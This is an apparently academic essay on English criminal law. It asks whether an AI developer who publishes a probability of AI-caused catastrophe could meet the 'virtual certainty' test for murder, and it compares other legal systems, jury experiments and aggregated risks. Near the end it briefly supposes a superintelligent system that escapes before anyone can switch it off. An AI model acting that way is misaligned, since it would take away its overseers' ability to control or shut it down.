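In most murder trials a percentage would be useless. The father in *Woollin* presumably made no estimate of the chance that he would fracture his son's skull. The jury had to infer what he realised from what he did and from common knowledge about babies. If the judge had set the threshold at 95%, the jurors could not have said whether the father had thought the chance was 94% or 96%. English judges also don't tell juries what percentage counts as being "sure" of guilt.

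To compare a developer's published p(doom) with the threshold for virtual certainty, a court would need to state that threshold as a number, and the words "barring some unforeseen intervention" make this harder. Jurors have to set freak events aside and ask what would happen otherwise. P(death | no unforeseen intervention) must be very close to 1, while the overall probability of death can be slightly lower. For example, if one flight in 500 lands somewhere other than planned, Lord Bridge's passenger has a 99.8% chance of reaching Manchester overall, and a chance of almost exactly 100% if nothing unforeseen happens to the plane.

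A prosecutor can't use this gap to bring in much lower probabilities by treating most of the ways people could survive as interventions. An intervention common enough to pull the overall probability well below 100% is one that people foresee. If one Manchester flight in four landed in Luton, the passenger would know that when he boarded, and nobody would call his arrival in Manchester a moral certainty.

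The same point answers an argument about "doom by default". Some people who worry about AI believe that catastrophe will happen unless somebody acts to prevent it. Suppose a developer believes this and thinks there is a 75% chance that somebody will prevent it. The prosecutor could say that she regards catastrophe as certain barring an intervention. *Matthews* gives this argument some support, since the trial judge asked whether Jonathan Coles's death was virtually certain unless somebody tried to save him. But a rescue that nobody has begun is different from one already under way. People are already working on alignment, perhaps including the developer herself, and she expects them to succeed, so her 75% consists almost entirely of interventions that she has foreseen.

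### Similar phrases in other systems

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the most useful comparison is with the Model Penal Code, a model set of criminal laws that the American Law Institute drafted in 1962. About two-thirds of US states have adopted at least part of it, according to *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026). Under the Code, a person causes a result "knowingly" if they are aware that it is "practically certain" that their conduct will cause it. The Code distinguishes this from acting "purposely", so an American court can hold someone responsible for a death they knew they would cause without finding that they intended it. The distinction seldom affects guilt, because knowledge is usually enough for the same offence, including murder.

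The Code gives no percentage for "practically certain". According to Macleod's *Belief States in Criminal Law*, legal commentators agree that the required level of confidence is above 50%, and probably well above it, since the Code treats awareness of a "substantial" risk as recklessness. They also agree that the level is the same whatever the person is alleged to know.

If the commentators are right about the second point, a lower probability does not count as knowledge just because all of humanity is at stake. High stakes can make a risk unreasonable, and so help to show recklessness, but a developer who thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe still does not know that it will happen.

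American jurors often hear a looser definition. Many judges also tell them that a person knows something if they are aware of a "high probability" of it and don't believe the opposite. The Code's drafters wrote this for facts, such as whether a bag contains drugs, but Macleod reports that jury instructions often present it simply as another way to prove knowledge. Some states also use weaker definitions. Ohio requires only awareness that a result is probable, which a developer who put the probability of catastrophe at 60% would satisfy, but one who put it at 25% probably would not.

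International criminal law is closer to the English test. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Law Commission's draft code used the same words. In 2007, one of the court's pre-trial chambers thought that knowingly accepting a risk could be enough, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. Another chamber rejected this in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, and read the phrase as requiring virtual certainty, in much the same sense as English law. The Appeals Chamber adopted virtual certainty in Lubanga's appeal in 2014.

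*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) applies Article 30's phrase to AI. Some lawyers argue that a person could meet the standard by training a system in one environment and deploying it in another where it predictably fails. That seems right if the system has failed in the second environment nearly every time. A commander who has watched a targeting system mistake schools for barracks in test after test can hardly say he expected it to do better in a real city. A forecast about superintelligence can't rest on such a record, because nobody has built a superintelligent system.

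Only one of these phrases, "virtually certain", has an official number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses it for a probability of 99% to 100%. On that scale, a virtually certain catastrophe leaves at most a 1% chance of avoiding it, whereas the developer who puts catastrophe at 25% sees a 75% chance of avoiding it. The most pessimistic developer in the last section put catastrophe at about 98%, which is also below the threshold.

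| Phrase | Where it applies | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual certainty | English law of murder | No official figure |
| Practically certain | Model Penal Code, for results | No official figure; commentators agree on more than 50%, and probably much more |
| Reasonably certain | Texas, for results | No official figure |
| Substantial probability | Illinois | No official figure |
| Probable | Ohio | More than 50% in ordinary usage |
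| Will occur in the ordinary course of events | International Criminal Court | No official figure; judges read it as virtual certainty |
| Virtually certain | Climate panel | 99% to 100% |

The climate scale isn't law and was designed to describe evidence, not to assign blame, but it is a reasonable guide to what careful people mean by "virtually certain". It also fits the earlier conclusion that a developer who put the probability of catastrophe at 99% would be in legal danger under the English test, while one who put it at 90% probably would not.

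### How much knowledge people treat as intention

Jurors have no probability scale to work from, and they bring their own ideas about knowledge and intention to a trial. In *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012) tested those ideas with stories about an employer who harms an employee. The researchers varied what the employer wanted and knew, and asked participants what civil or criminal liability the employer should face.

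Participants treated an employer who knew that the harm would happen as having caused it intentionally, which is roughly what the law does. They also considered an employer who knowingly put somebody at even a low risk to be as responsible as one who meant to cause the harm. When asked to choose the best description of the employer's state of mind, they did not call the risk-taking intentional, but they largely ignored this distinction when deciding what should happen to the employer. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to "hot" moral judgments, which influenced the penalties more than people's "cold" classification of mental states did.

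Participants' judgments also depended on exactly what the employer knew. Their judgments didn't change if he knew that someone would get hurt but not who. If he didn't know when it would happen, they were less likely to judge the harm intentional. If he didn't know how it would happen, few participants judged it intentional, and participants imposed much smaller penalties.

A developer who fears catastrophe is usually unsure both when and how it would happen. That uncertainty does not in itself excuse her in law. Someone who locks the doors of a crowded hall and sets fire to it need not know whether the smoke or the flames will kill people. The uncertainty may still affect a jury, with fairly good reason, because a person who cannot say how something would happen is often less sure that it will. However, the experiments concerned an employer and an injured worker, and many of the penalties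 were civil, so participants may have been more willing to make the employer pay than they would have been to convict him of murder.

Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, studied jurors' task more directly. They gave jury-eligible Americans short stories about a man called John, accused of a different crime in each. In one, John's uncle, who spends time with drug dealers, pays him $100 to take a bag across the Mexican border and says with a wink that "it's just coffee". Participants read the Model Penal Code's definitions and chose the one that best described John's state of mind.

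When the story made John's knowledge obvious, for instance because he looked inside the bag and saw the drugs, 81% of answers were that he knew. When he had only good reason to suspect, 28% were that he knew, 40% that he was reckless and 30% that he was negligent. The researchers accepted knowledge as a plausible answer in the second case because the stories left readers to judge how strong John's suspicions were, so the 28% aren't clearly mistakes.

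In a second experiment, the researchers removed any mention of a required mental state and asked only whether John was guilty. For seven of the nine crimes, about four in five participants convicted him when he had strong grounds for suspicion, and about two in three did so even when the grounds were weak. People therefore set the threshold well below knowledge when they are free to choose it.

These experiments tested knowledge of a fact, such as what is in a bag, whereas the English test concerns knowledge that a result will follow. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, concerned results. The researchers told participants outright what the offender was thinking, for example that he "was aware of a substantial risk" of causing the victim's death. As Ginther and colleagues recount, participants still had trouble distinguishing reckless offenders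 from knowing ones, and did not consistently punish the two differently. This finding is more worrying for a developer because it suggests that jurors might confuse awareness of a serious risk with knowledge even when told clearly what she foresaw.

### Whether worse outcomes seem more intentional

In 2003, Joshua Knobe published the best-known experiment on side effects. In one version, the chairman of a company hears that a new strategy will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the strategy will help the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but most people say that he did not help it intentionally. He foresees the side effect equally clearly in both versions, so whether the side effect is good or bad appears to affect whether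 people call it intentional.

Trained judges have shown this pattern too. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), gave both versions to 36 French judges with an average of almost 17 years of experience. 86% of the judges called the harm intentional, and only 11% said the same of the help. In a similar study of 59 French lawyers, the figures were 59% and 21%.

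A second experiment, with 32 other judges, compared two harms of different severity. A mayor approves a new road, saying that he doesn't care at all about the environment. In one version the building work disturbs some animals but everything later returns to normal, and in the other the animals die. The judges rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the mayor harmed the environment intentionally. The average was 3.33 for the milder harm and 5.18 for the worse one, and ratings of how much he was to blame rose by a similar amount. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde suggest that the wish to blame someone may lead people to exaggerate how intentional the harm was.

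If this finding carried over to AI, it would count against any developer on trial, because no harm is worse than the death of everyone. It would also be a fault in the judges' reasoning, because the severity of the harm can affect the sentence but should not affect whether the defendant intended it.

Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues offer a less troubling explanation in *Not as Bad as Painted?* (2020). In the milder version the animals recover completely, so some people may think the mayor did no harm. They would then disagree that he harmed the environment intentionally, whatever they think about his state of mind.

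They repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 advanced law students and 80 people without legal training. Both groups again gave higher ratings when the animals died, averaging 4.95 against 4.20 for the law students and 6.00 against 4.48 for the others. Five law students said they had disagreed because there was no harm. Without them, the difference among law students shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the one untrained participant who gave the same reason did not change that group's result, so this explanation works better for people with legal training.

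The researchers then wrote four new stories in which even the milder version involved clear harm. In one, a senior doctor tests a drug that makes patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. Among 394 participants, about half of them law students, the worse version did not significantly increase judgments of intention.

This weakens the case for a general severity effect, but it doesn't rule one out for extinction. Participants rated the worse harms in the new stories as only slightly worse, with law students giving averages of 5.75 and 5.44 out of 7. Prochownik and colleagues acknowledge that a larger contrast might restore the effect. A murder trial already concerns at least one death, so for a developer the comparison that matters is between one death and billions. That contrast is enormous, but people's judgments of intention might hardly change once somebody has died.

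### When jurors can also say "recklessly"

Jurors' answers depend on which other descriptions they have in mind. Mott and Solomon asked Americans to imagine being jurors at the trial of Joseph, who steals a car and flees from the police at about ninety miles per hour. It is the middle of the day and there is little traffic. Joseph crosses to the wrong side of a highway, comes round a curve, hits another car and kills its driver. The judge explains that he is guilty of second-degree murder only if he caused the death knowingly, which means he was aware that it was practically certain.

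In the first version of the experiment, all 202 participants received the same facts and the same definition of knowledge. Some chose between "knowingly" and "not knowingly", and 73% of them chose "knowingly". Others could also choose "recklessly", and only 17% of them chose "knowingly", while 80% chose "recklessly".

A forced choice might exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also asked about knowledge and recklessness in separate yes-or-no questions. Among 198 new participants, 58% said yes to knowledge when that was the only question, but 34% did when they were also asked about recklessness, though they could say yes to both. A further study of 317 people found a similar fall, from 54% to 34%, and reading the legal definitions made almost no difference.

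People might have said "knowingly" only because they wanted some way to condemn Joseph. To test this, the researchers told one of two groups about recklessness, then asked both only whether Joseph acted knowingly. Among the 243 participants, 44% of those told about recklessness said he did, compared with 57% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, but a larger sample that combined this study with a near-identical one showed a similar difference. So hearing about recklessness seems to narrow what people mean by "knowingly", although being able to choose recklessness as an answer has a larger effect.

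A change in individual jurors' answers can have a much larger effect on a unanimous verdict. If six jurors decided independently and each had a 58% chance of finding knowledge, all six would find it about 4% of the time. At 34% each, they would all find it about 0.15% of the time. Real jurors discuss the case and influence one another, so these figures are illustrations and don't predict actual verdicts.

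Driving the wrong way down a fairly empty highway is extremely dangerous, but it doesn't make a fatal crash practically certain. Surprisingly, more than half of the participants still said that Joseph caused the death knowingly when nothing reminded them of recklessness. Their threshold for "practically certain" was far below the climate panel's 99%.

### The developer at 25% in front of a jury

None of these studies used the English direction or a story about human extinction, so they can only suggest how a jury would treat the developer. The scale of the harm and her decision to carry on despite knowing the risk may make jurors more willing to say that she intended the harm. The option of a lesser category and her uncertainty about how the deaths would happen should make them less willing.

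The developer's case differs from these stories in two ways that should help her. Knobe's chairman and the French mayor both say they don't care about the harm, whereas she says she wants to prevent it. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde note that regret by the person who causes a harm can disrupt the usual pattern of answers. The stories also present the side effect as something that will happen, but she thinks it probably won't.

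Subtracting one experimental result from another would not give the net effect, because the studies had different participants and tested different words, and some of the samples were small. The effect of offering a lesser category is better supported than the effect of severity, since it appeared repeatedly in larger samples. It is also easier to apply here, because an English jury in a murder trial can often convict of manslaughter instead, and "reckless" is a very natural description of someone who takes a 25% chance with everyone's life. If the judge explained that option clearly, most jurors would probably prefer it to saying that she intended the deaths.

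The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Mott and Solomon quote, thought that someone who kills people as a foreseen but unwanted by-product does so neither intentionally nor unintentionally, and that "knowingly" is a better word. The English law of murder has no separate category for killing knowingly, though one might suit a more pessimistic developer. A jury that believed a developer was 99% sure of killing everyone might call it intention simply because "unintentionally" sounds absurd. If the developer put the probability at 25%, the jury would feel much less of this pressure, because "recklessly" already fits.

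A murder charge that relied only on the developer's 25% estimate should not reach the jury. An English judge must stop a case if no properly directed jury could convict on the evidence, and foresight of a one-in-four chance cannot satisfy the subjective limb. Jurors' habits matter more when the evidence of what she believed is mixed. Suppose she said 25% in interviews but once wrote to a colleague, "This is going to kill us all." That might be a sincere prediction or a bad joke, and a juror horrified by the result may be too quick to take the message literally.

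## Repeated risks, separate risks and one risk shared by everyone

A developer may build many systems, each with its own chance of killing everyone, or sell a product that puts each of a billion users at a tiny risk. Either way, the chance that somebody eventually dies can come very close to 100%, even though no single risk does. A prosecutor could try to establish virtual certainty by combining these risks, but that argument mostly fails for murder. If it worked, it would apply more readily to car makers, who can be almost certain that some people will die in their cars, than to someone who takes a single one-in-four risk of killing everyone.

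### Many systems with a small risk each

If each system has probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n systems causes one is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or one minus the chance that none does. At 10% per system, the chance that ten systems cause no catastrophe is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 65%. It passes 99% at the 44th system.

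In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) applies this reasoning to the release of new models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against using such a figure to approve releases one at a time. A company that accepts 2% for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its rivals, and after "a few dozen releases" humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. By the formula, the probability of extinction passes 50% at the 35th release and 99% at the 228th.

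A published p(doom) usually can't go into the formula as p, because it already covers all the systems that the speaker expects anyone to build. If a developer's p(doom) is 25%, using that figure for each of ten systems would count the same danger ten times. Spreading it evenly over the ten gives each a risk of only about 2.8%.

The risks are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, in which case none of her systems is dangerous, or hard, in which case each has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Her first system then carries a 10% risk, as before. But ten systems carry a risk of about 45%, not 65%, and no number of systems can take the total above 50%. Ten harmless systems would also be evidence that alignment is easy, so she would put the risk from the eleventh at about 2%. (She should take less comfort from this if the eleventh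 is far more capable than the others, since it could fail in ways that they couldn't.)

### One act or a course of conduct

Even if the risks are independent, the law may not let anyone combine them. If a developer plans to release 44 systems with a 10% risk each, the first sixteen might do no harm and the seventeenth might kill millions of people. The seventeenth release would be the act that caused the deaths, and the developer would have foreseen a 10% chance of killing anyone when she made it.

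English law generally requires a defendant to have the guilty state of mind when doing the act that causes death, although courts sometimes treat several acts as one. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), some men struck a victim on the head as part of a plan to kill him, wrongly believed he was dead, and rolled him over a low cliff. He died of exposure. The men argued that they did not intend to kill him when they left him there, because they thought he was already dead. The Privy Council, hearing an appeal from what is now Lesotho, refused to divide the events in this way.

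The men in *Thabo Meli* had intended to kill from the start, and the court joined their acts to connect that intention with the death. Joining 44 releases would be a much bigger step, because the prosecutor would be trying to create an intention out of 44 lesser states of mind. The *Woollin* direction refers to "the defendant's actions" in the plural, but that is weak support for joining the releases, since the father in that case was on trial for a single throw. Parliament has defined some offences, such as harassment, by a course of conduct, but not murder.

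The developer can also reconsider before each release. She might stop after a near miss, run out of money or find a safer method. So 99% is the chance of catastrophe if she releases all 44 systems, and her actual forecast at the start should be lower.

But being able to stop lowers her forecast only if she thinks she might stop. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate for the thrill. Every night he puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger once. After 26 nights the chance that he has killed the housemate is above 99%. If he has firmly decided to do this for a year, he knows that the housemate will almost certainly die, even though he could stop on any night and hopes each time that the gun won't fire. A jury might well treat the year as one plan, and that would seem fair.

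The prosecution's case is strongest if one decision starts the whole series. Suppose a developer launches a programme that no human can stop, in which each AI system builds and releases its successor. If she believes the programme as a whole has a 99% chance of killing everyone, she foresees their deaths as the result of one act, the launch. It no longer matters that each system carries a risk of only 10%.

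### A tiny risk to each of a billion users

If a product has a one in ten million chance of killing each of its billion users, and the risks are independent, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 100. The chance that nobody dies is about e^−100, which is effectively zero. Five expected deaths are enough to make it more than 99% certain that a product will kill somebody, and nearly every successful car or power tool must reach that level.

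Hardly anyone thinks that the head of a car company is a murderer. Yet the words of the *Woollin* direction seem to fit this maker, who knows that selling the product is virtually certain to result in a death. Murder doesn't require a victim whom the killer could name, since a terrorist who leaves a bomb in a station need not know who will be standing next to it.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes individualized knowledge from statistical knowledge. A driver has individualized knowledge when he knows he is about to hit a particular pedestrian. A construction company has statistical knowledge when it confidently predicts that some workers will be injured on a large project. The law usually treats acting with statistical knowledge as much less blameworthy, and often as not blameworthy at all. Simons thinks this is broadly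 right but surprisingly hard to explain.

The explanation can't be that the company doesn't know who will be hurt, because the terrorist doesn't know either. Not knowing who would be hurt also didn't matter to the participants in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues.

A better explanation is that cars and buildings are worth the deaths. In English law this could mean that the killing isn't unlawful, and so isn't murder. This explanation covers most cases, but not those in which the maker took an unjustified risk. In 1980 Ford stood trial in Indiana over the deaths of three teenagers whose Pinto caught fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. The prosecution said Ford knew the fuel tank was dangerous, but charged the company only with reckless homicide, and the jury acquitted.

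Simons therefore proposes a "special aggregation principle". Roughly, knowing that you will harm somebody doesn't carry its usual blame if you are certain only because you have added up many small risks, over many acts or many people.

The best argument for the principle is about scale. A careful builder who puts up one house has a very small chance of losing a worker. If he puts up ten thousand with the same care, he can be almost sure that somebody will die. Without the principle, he would become a knowing killer at some point just by building more houses, and he could avoid that by splitting his business into a thousand small firms, which would make no worker any safer.

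The principle has more trouble with deliberate wrongdoing. Someone who hides one poisoned pill among a million bottles exposes each buyer to only a one-in-a-million risk, but he is plainly a murderer if somebody takes it. Simons's principle can accommodate this case as long as it depends on where the certainty comes from. The poisoner's certainty comes from planting a pill that will kill whoever swallows it, not from adding up the small risks to each buyer.

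The principle is harder to accept in the case of a manufacturer who learns that a cheap ingredient gives each pill an independent one-in-a-million chance of being lethal, and sells a hundred million of them anyway to save some money. He expects about 100 deaths and the poisoner expects one, but the principle makes him the less culpable of the two because his certainty comes entirely from adding up small, independent risks. That is hard to believe. Simons says only that statistical knowledge is *ordinarily* less culpable, which leaves room for an exception here. The principle is more convincing as an explanation of why careful companies aren't killers than as a defence of a manufacturer this callous.

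A prosecutor who wants to add together the repeated risks from a developer's 44 releases has to explain why the same method wouldn't make the builder of ten thousand houses a murderer. The prosecutor could say that the builder's risks were reasonable and the developer's weren't, but that is an argument about recklessness rather than intention.

### The same risk for everyone at once

A risk of extinction differs from the risk of using a power tool because either everyone dies or nobody does. A 25% chance of killing all eight billion people means two billion expected deaths, but also a 75% chance that nobody dies. Häggström gives a smaller example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which means 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on such calculations when the probability is tiny and the harm is vast. The chance that this model kills anyone is still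 only one in a million.

| Activity | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance that anybody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned pill among a million bottles, all of them used | 1 in a million | 1 | Practically 100% |
| Product with a billion users and separate risks | 1 in 10 million | 100 | Practically 100% |
| AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.0001% |
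| AI system with a 25% chance of killing everyone | 25% | 2 billion | 25% |

The last row has 20 million times as many expected deaths as the product in the second row, but only the maker of the product can be virtually certain of killing somebody. This seems absurd if the law of murder is meant to single out the worst killers, because a prosecutor could more easily prove certainty against a company whose product kills 100 people in a billion than against one that risks human extinction.

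Part of the oddity comes from asking whether *anybody* will die. For any particular person, the AI system is 2.5 million times more dangerous than the product. But a court couldn't ask only about particular people, because the poisoner and the terrorist would then escape. It would do better to ask whether any single act by the defendant was virtually certain to kill somebody, without adding up separate risks. The poisoner and the terrorist meet this test, and so does a developer who is 99% sure that her next system will kill everyone, if she is right. The careful car maker and the developer who puts the risk at 25% don't meet it.

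A more serious objection concerns a developer who must choose between a system that is sure to kill a thousand people and one with a 25% chance of killing everyone. The second choice is much worse, but it would leave her safer from a murder charge, because the test depends on how sure she was that people would die, regardless of how many. The objection would be decisive if murder were the only serious charge available. But English law can also punish reckless killing with life imprisonment, so the objection is a better argument for taking extreme recklessness very seriously than for calling it intention.

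### Climate deaths as homicide

In the law review article *Climate Homicide* (2024), Arkush and Braman make a case of this kind against fossil fuel companies. They argue that American prosecutors could charge the companies with every type of homicide short of first-degree murder, which they don't assess. No prosecutor had brought such a charge when they wrote.

They explicitly do not claim that the companies intended the deaths, and describe the harm as a side effect of the pursuit of profit. They rely on other states of mind:

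- For negligent homicide, the companies should have been aware of the risk of death.
- For involuntary manslaughter, they were aware of it and consciously disregarded it.
- For "depraved heart" murder, they were so reckless that they showed extreme indifference to human life.
- For misdemeanor manslaughter and felony murder, they caused death by committing another crime, such as fraud, and the prosecution may not have to prove what they thought about the deaths.

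Arkush and Braman stop short of claiming intention, even though their evidence of foresight is better than anything available against AI developers. An industry memo used the phrase "globally catastrophic" in 1980, and the companies' own research made accurate projections. Climate deaths are also spread across a very large number of people, so the companies could be practically certain of causing some of them. But this is statistical knowledge, and a prosecutor who charges recklessness doesn't need to decide whether it counts as real knowledge.

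Nobody can say which victim of a heatwave would have lived if one company had sold less oil. Arkush and Braman argue that prosecutors don't always have to identify which death a defendant caused, or which shot was fatal. In one of their examples, several people fired guns and a bystander died. Nobody established whose bullet it was, but a court held that the defendant could still be found to have contributed to the death.

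Their argument about depraved-heart murder applies quite well to AI. They say the core question at trial would be whether the companies knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of contributing to anyone's death. A developer who has published a 25% estimate, and expects her own company to be responsible for much of that risk, would have to argue that it was justified. Even a developer with a low estimate might still be convicted. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a young man in Pennsylvania loaded one bullet into a revolver, in the chamber he believed would fire last, then pointed it at his friend and pulled the trigger. The shot killed his friend, which evidently horrified him, and he was convicted of second-degree murder. England has no equivalent of depraved-heart murder, so the same reasoning would point to manslaughter there.

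Other parts of the argument carry over less well. Climate change already kills at least scores of Americans every year, by the article's cautious count, whereas an AI catastrophe hasn't happened. The article also relies heavily on its accusation that the companies misled the public about the danger for decades. That deception would weaken any defence that drivers and airlines chose to burn the fuel, and the article uses it as the fraud underlying a felony murder charge, although no state lists fraud among the felonies that can support one. A developer who tells interviewers that her work might kill everyone is hardly hiding the danger. Her position would be closer to the oil companies' if she gave that general warning but concealed a test result showing that a specific system was dangerous.

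Arkush and Braman also compare the companies' conduct to spinning a revolver once, aiming it at humanity and pulling the trigger repeatedly. Because the cylinder isn't spun again, each harmless pull makes the next more dangerous. With one bullet in six chambers, the sixth pull is certain to fire if the first five don't. AI development may resemble this more than it resembles 44 independent risks, because each system is more capable than the last and there may be some level of capability that nobody can control. But a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% isn't sure that the gun is loaded. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that one of her next six systems is lethal, and that each is equally likely to be the one, she foresees a risk of about 4% from the first and, if the first five prove harmless, about 5% from the sixth.

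## Results that are certain only if the plan succeeds

A man hides a bomb in an insured parcel and sends it by air to claim the insurance money when it blows up. He has nothing against the crew, but he knows that they will die if the bomb goes off in flight. If the bomb is reliable, this is the textbook case of oblique intention. Suppose instead he knows that bombs of this type fail half the time. He then foresees only a 50% chance of killing anyone, which is far short of virtual certainty, but he is still as sure that the crew will die if his plan works.

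Conditional certainty is the belief that a result is virtually certain if one's plan succeeds, whatever the chance that it succeeds. It is the strongest basis for finding intention in a developer with a modest p(doom), because she may doubt that she can build superintelligence while having very little doubt about what it would do.

### The 1989 and 1993 drafts

The Law Commission discussed the unreliable bomb in a 2005 consultation paper, *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?*, because its earlier drafts had not dealt with the case well. Under its 1989 draft criminal code, a person intends a result if he acts in order to bring it about, or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". A bomb that fails every other time does not kill people in the ordinary course of events, so the bomber falls outside this definition. Yet the Commission wrote that "everyone seems to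 agree" that he should count as intending to kill.

The Commission's 1993 draft criminal law bill, which dealt with non-fatal offences, closed this gap. It required only that the bomber know the result "would occur in the ordinary course of events" if he succeeded "in his purpose of causing some other result", here the destruction of the parcel. A court would assume that he destroys the parcel and ask what else he knew would happen, so the bomb's failure rate would no longer matter.

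This seems right for the bomber. Suppose two men send identical parcels, except that one has bought a cheaper, less reliable detonator. If his bomb goes off and kills the crew, it would be strange for him to escape a murder conviction because the bomb was less likely to work. Both men hope their bombs will explode and know that an explosion would kill the crew. The odds of success are already irrelevant to direct intention.

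Under the 1993 wording, most reckless people also do not count as intending the harm they risk. If the driver on the country lane succeeds in overtaking safely, the cyclist is unhurt, whereas the bomber kills people only if his plan succeeds.

After *Woollin*, J.C. Smith noticed that the draft applied only to people who were trying to cause some other result. The father in that case was not, because he threw his son to vent his anger. In 2005 the Commission therefore proposed that a person would intend a result if they knew it was virtually certain, or if they knew it would be virtually certain if they succeeded in causing some other result. The Commission added that the chance of success need not be high.

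### Whether English law accepts the conditional version

The *Woollin* direction does not cover results that are certain only if the plan succeeds. It requires the result to be virtually certain "barring some unforeseen intervention", and if a man knows that his detonator fails half the time, its failure is not unforeseen. The Law Commission conceded in 2005 that the common law "does not appear to meet" this case, and suggested extra words for the direction in case Parliament preferred to codify it. But the Commission left those words out of its final recommendation in 2006, which its 2025 call for evidence reproduces.

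A prosecutor could still ask a higher court to extend the rule, since none of the murder cases from *Smith* to *Woollin* involved a weapon that the defendant expected to fail. English law also recognises conditional intent, but that would not help the prosecutor much. When bank robbers agree to shoot an employee if necessary and one of them does, all of them can be guilty of murder because they had decided to kill under that condition. The bomber has not decided to kill anyone, even conditionally, and only knows that people will die if his plan succeeds.

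Lord Bridge's passenger on the Manchester plane doesn't settle the question either, because only a freak event will stop him from reaching Manchester. Suppose instead that a strike grounds half the flights after boarding. It would still be natural to say that he intends to go to Manchester, since he will end up there if he escapes on this plane. Now suppose that every flight leaves but half land at Luton. It is then much less natural to say that he intends to go to Manchester. Both changes halve his chance of getting there, but only the second allows him to escape without going to Manchester.

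Lord Bridge also gave a harder example in *Moloney*, and judges have disagreed about it. A terrorist plants a time bomb in a public building and gives enough warning for everyone to leave. He knows that a bomb disposal squad will almost certainly try to defuse the bomb, and it explodes and kills a member of the squad. Lord Bridge used this example to question whether murder must be "aimed at" someone. Lord Hailsham said in the same case that the terrorist's intention "may well prove to have been obvious". The House of Lords was more cautious thirteen years later in *Woollin*, where Lord Steyn was content to leave this kind of killing to manslaughter, since the terrorist may realistically not have foreseen the squad member's death as virtually certain.

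The conditional version would not change Lord Steyn's result. If the terrorist's purpose is to destroy the building, he can succeed without killing anyone. Officers are certain to come, but the bomb may explode before they reach it, so it is not certain that any of them will die. He intends their deaths only if he wants the bomb to kill them, and then he intends them directly.

Another way to convict him of murder would be to make an intention to endanger life sufficient. The Law Commission cites Antje Pedain's *Intention and the terrorist example* (2003) in support of this view, but doubted that it would draw the line in the right place. The Commission was not sure that a terrorist who bombs a city street to damage property, or a person who wantonly shoots into a busy shop, intends to create a risk to life as such.

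It would be even harder to say this of a developer. A terrorist may want people to be in danger, because a harmless bomb would frighten nobody. A developer gains nothing from the danger and would prefer an equally capable system that was perfectly safe. A prosecutor might reply that the developer is certain she is creating a *risk*, even if the risk is only 25%, and so obliquely intends to endanger life. But almost anyone who knowingly takes a risk is certain that the risk exists. If that certainty were enough, most recklessness would become intention, and the driver on the country lane would be a murderer if he killed the cyclist.

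### Two developers with the same p(doom)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that her company will build superintelligence, and a 95% chance that it will kill everyone if built. If she expects no catastrophe from any other source, her p(doom) is 30% × 95%, or 28.5%. Another developer is 95% sure that his company will build superintelligence but thinks there is only a 30% chance that it will kill everyone if built. On the same assumption, his p(doom) is also 28.5%.

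They would give the same answer in an interview, but only the first developer resembles the insurance bomber. She doubts her company's ability to build the thing and hardly doubts that it would be lethal. The second expects to succeed and expects people to survive his success. (The terrorist's percentages in the table are invented too.)

| Person | Chance that the plan succeeds | Chance of death if it does | Chance of both |
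|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance bomber with an unreliable bomb | 50% | Almost 100% | About 50% |
| Terrorist who gives a warning | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Developer who doubts that her company can build superintelligence | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Developer who expects his company to build it | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

Even the first developer might not satisfy a conditional rule, because a one-in-twenty chance of survival is rather more likely than a freak event. If she put the conditional chance of death at 99% instead, her p(doom) would rise only to 29.7%, which an interviewer would probably round to the same number. We can therefore infer very little from the overall figure about whether she is conditionally certain.

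The bomber has no decisions left to make once he has sent the parcel, but a developer usually does. If the first developer's company builds a superintelligent system and she knows it, her 30% estimate no longer matters. She now foresees a 95% chance of killing everyone if she releases it, and a court can apply the ordinary *Woollin* direction to the release. A conditional rule would make a difference only if she had to act before knowing whether the plan had worked. For example, she might start a training run that has a 30% chance of producing superintelligence, believing that the system would escape before anyone could switch it off.

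The rule could also matter for attempted murder. If conditional certainty counted as an intention to kill, the first developer could in principle be guilty of trying to kill everyone, even if her training run produced only a harmless chatbot. She would be in the same position as the bomber whose device failed, provided that starting the run was more than mere preparation. This result is uncomfortable because nobody was ever in danger, but it follows naturally from judging her by what she believed.

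### Who holds both the aim and the belief

A developer has conditional certainty only if she is trying to build superintelligence and believes that it would almost certainly kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that it would, but they want nobody to build it. The heads of the leading companies aim to build it, or have an aim close to that, but those who publish estimates of the risk don't seem to think that deaths are almost certain.

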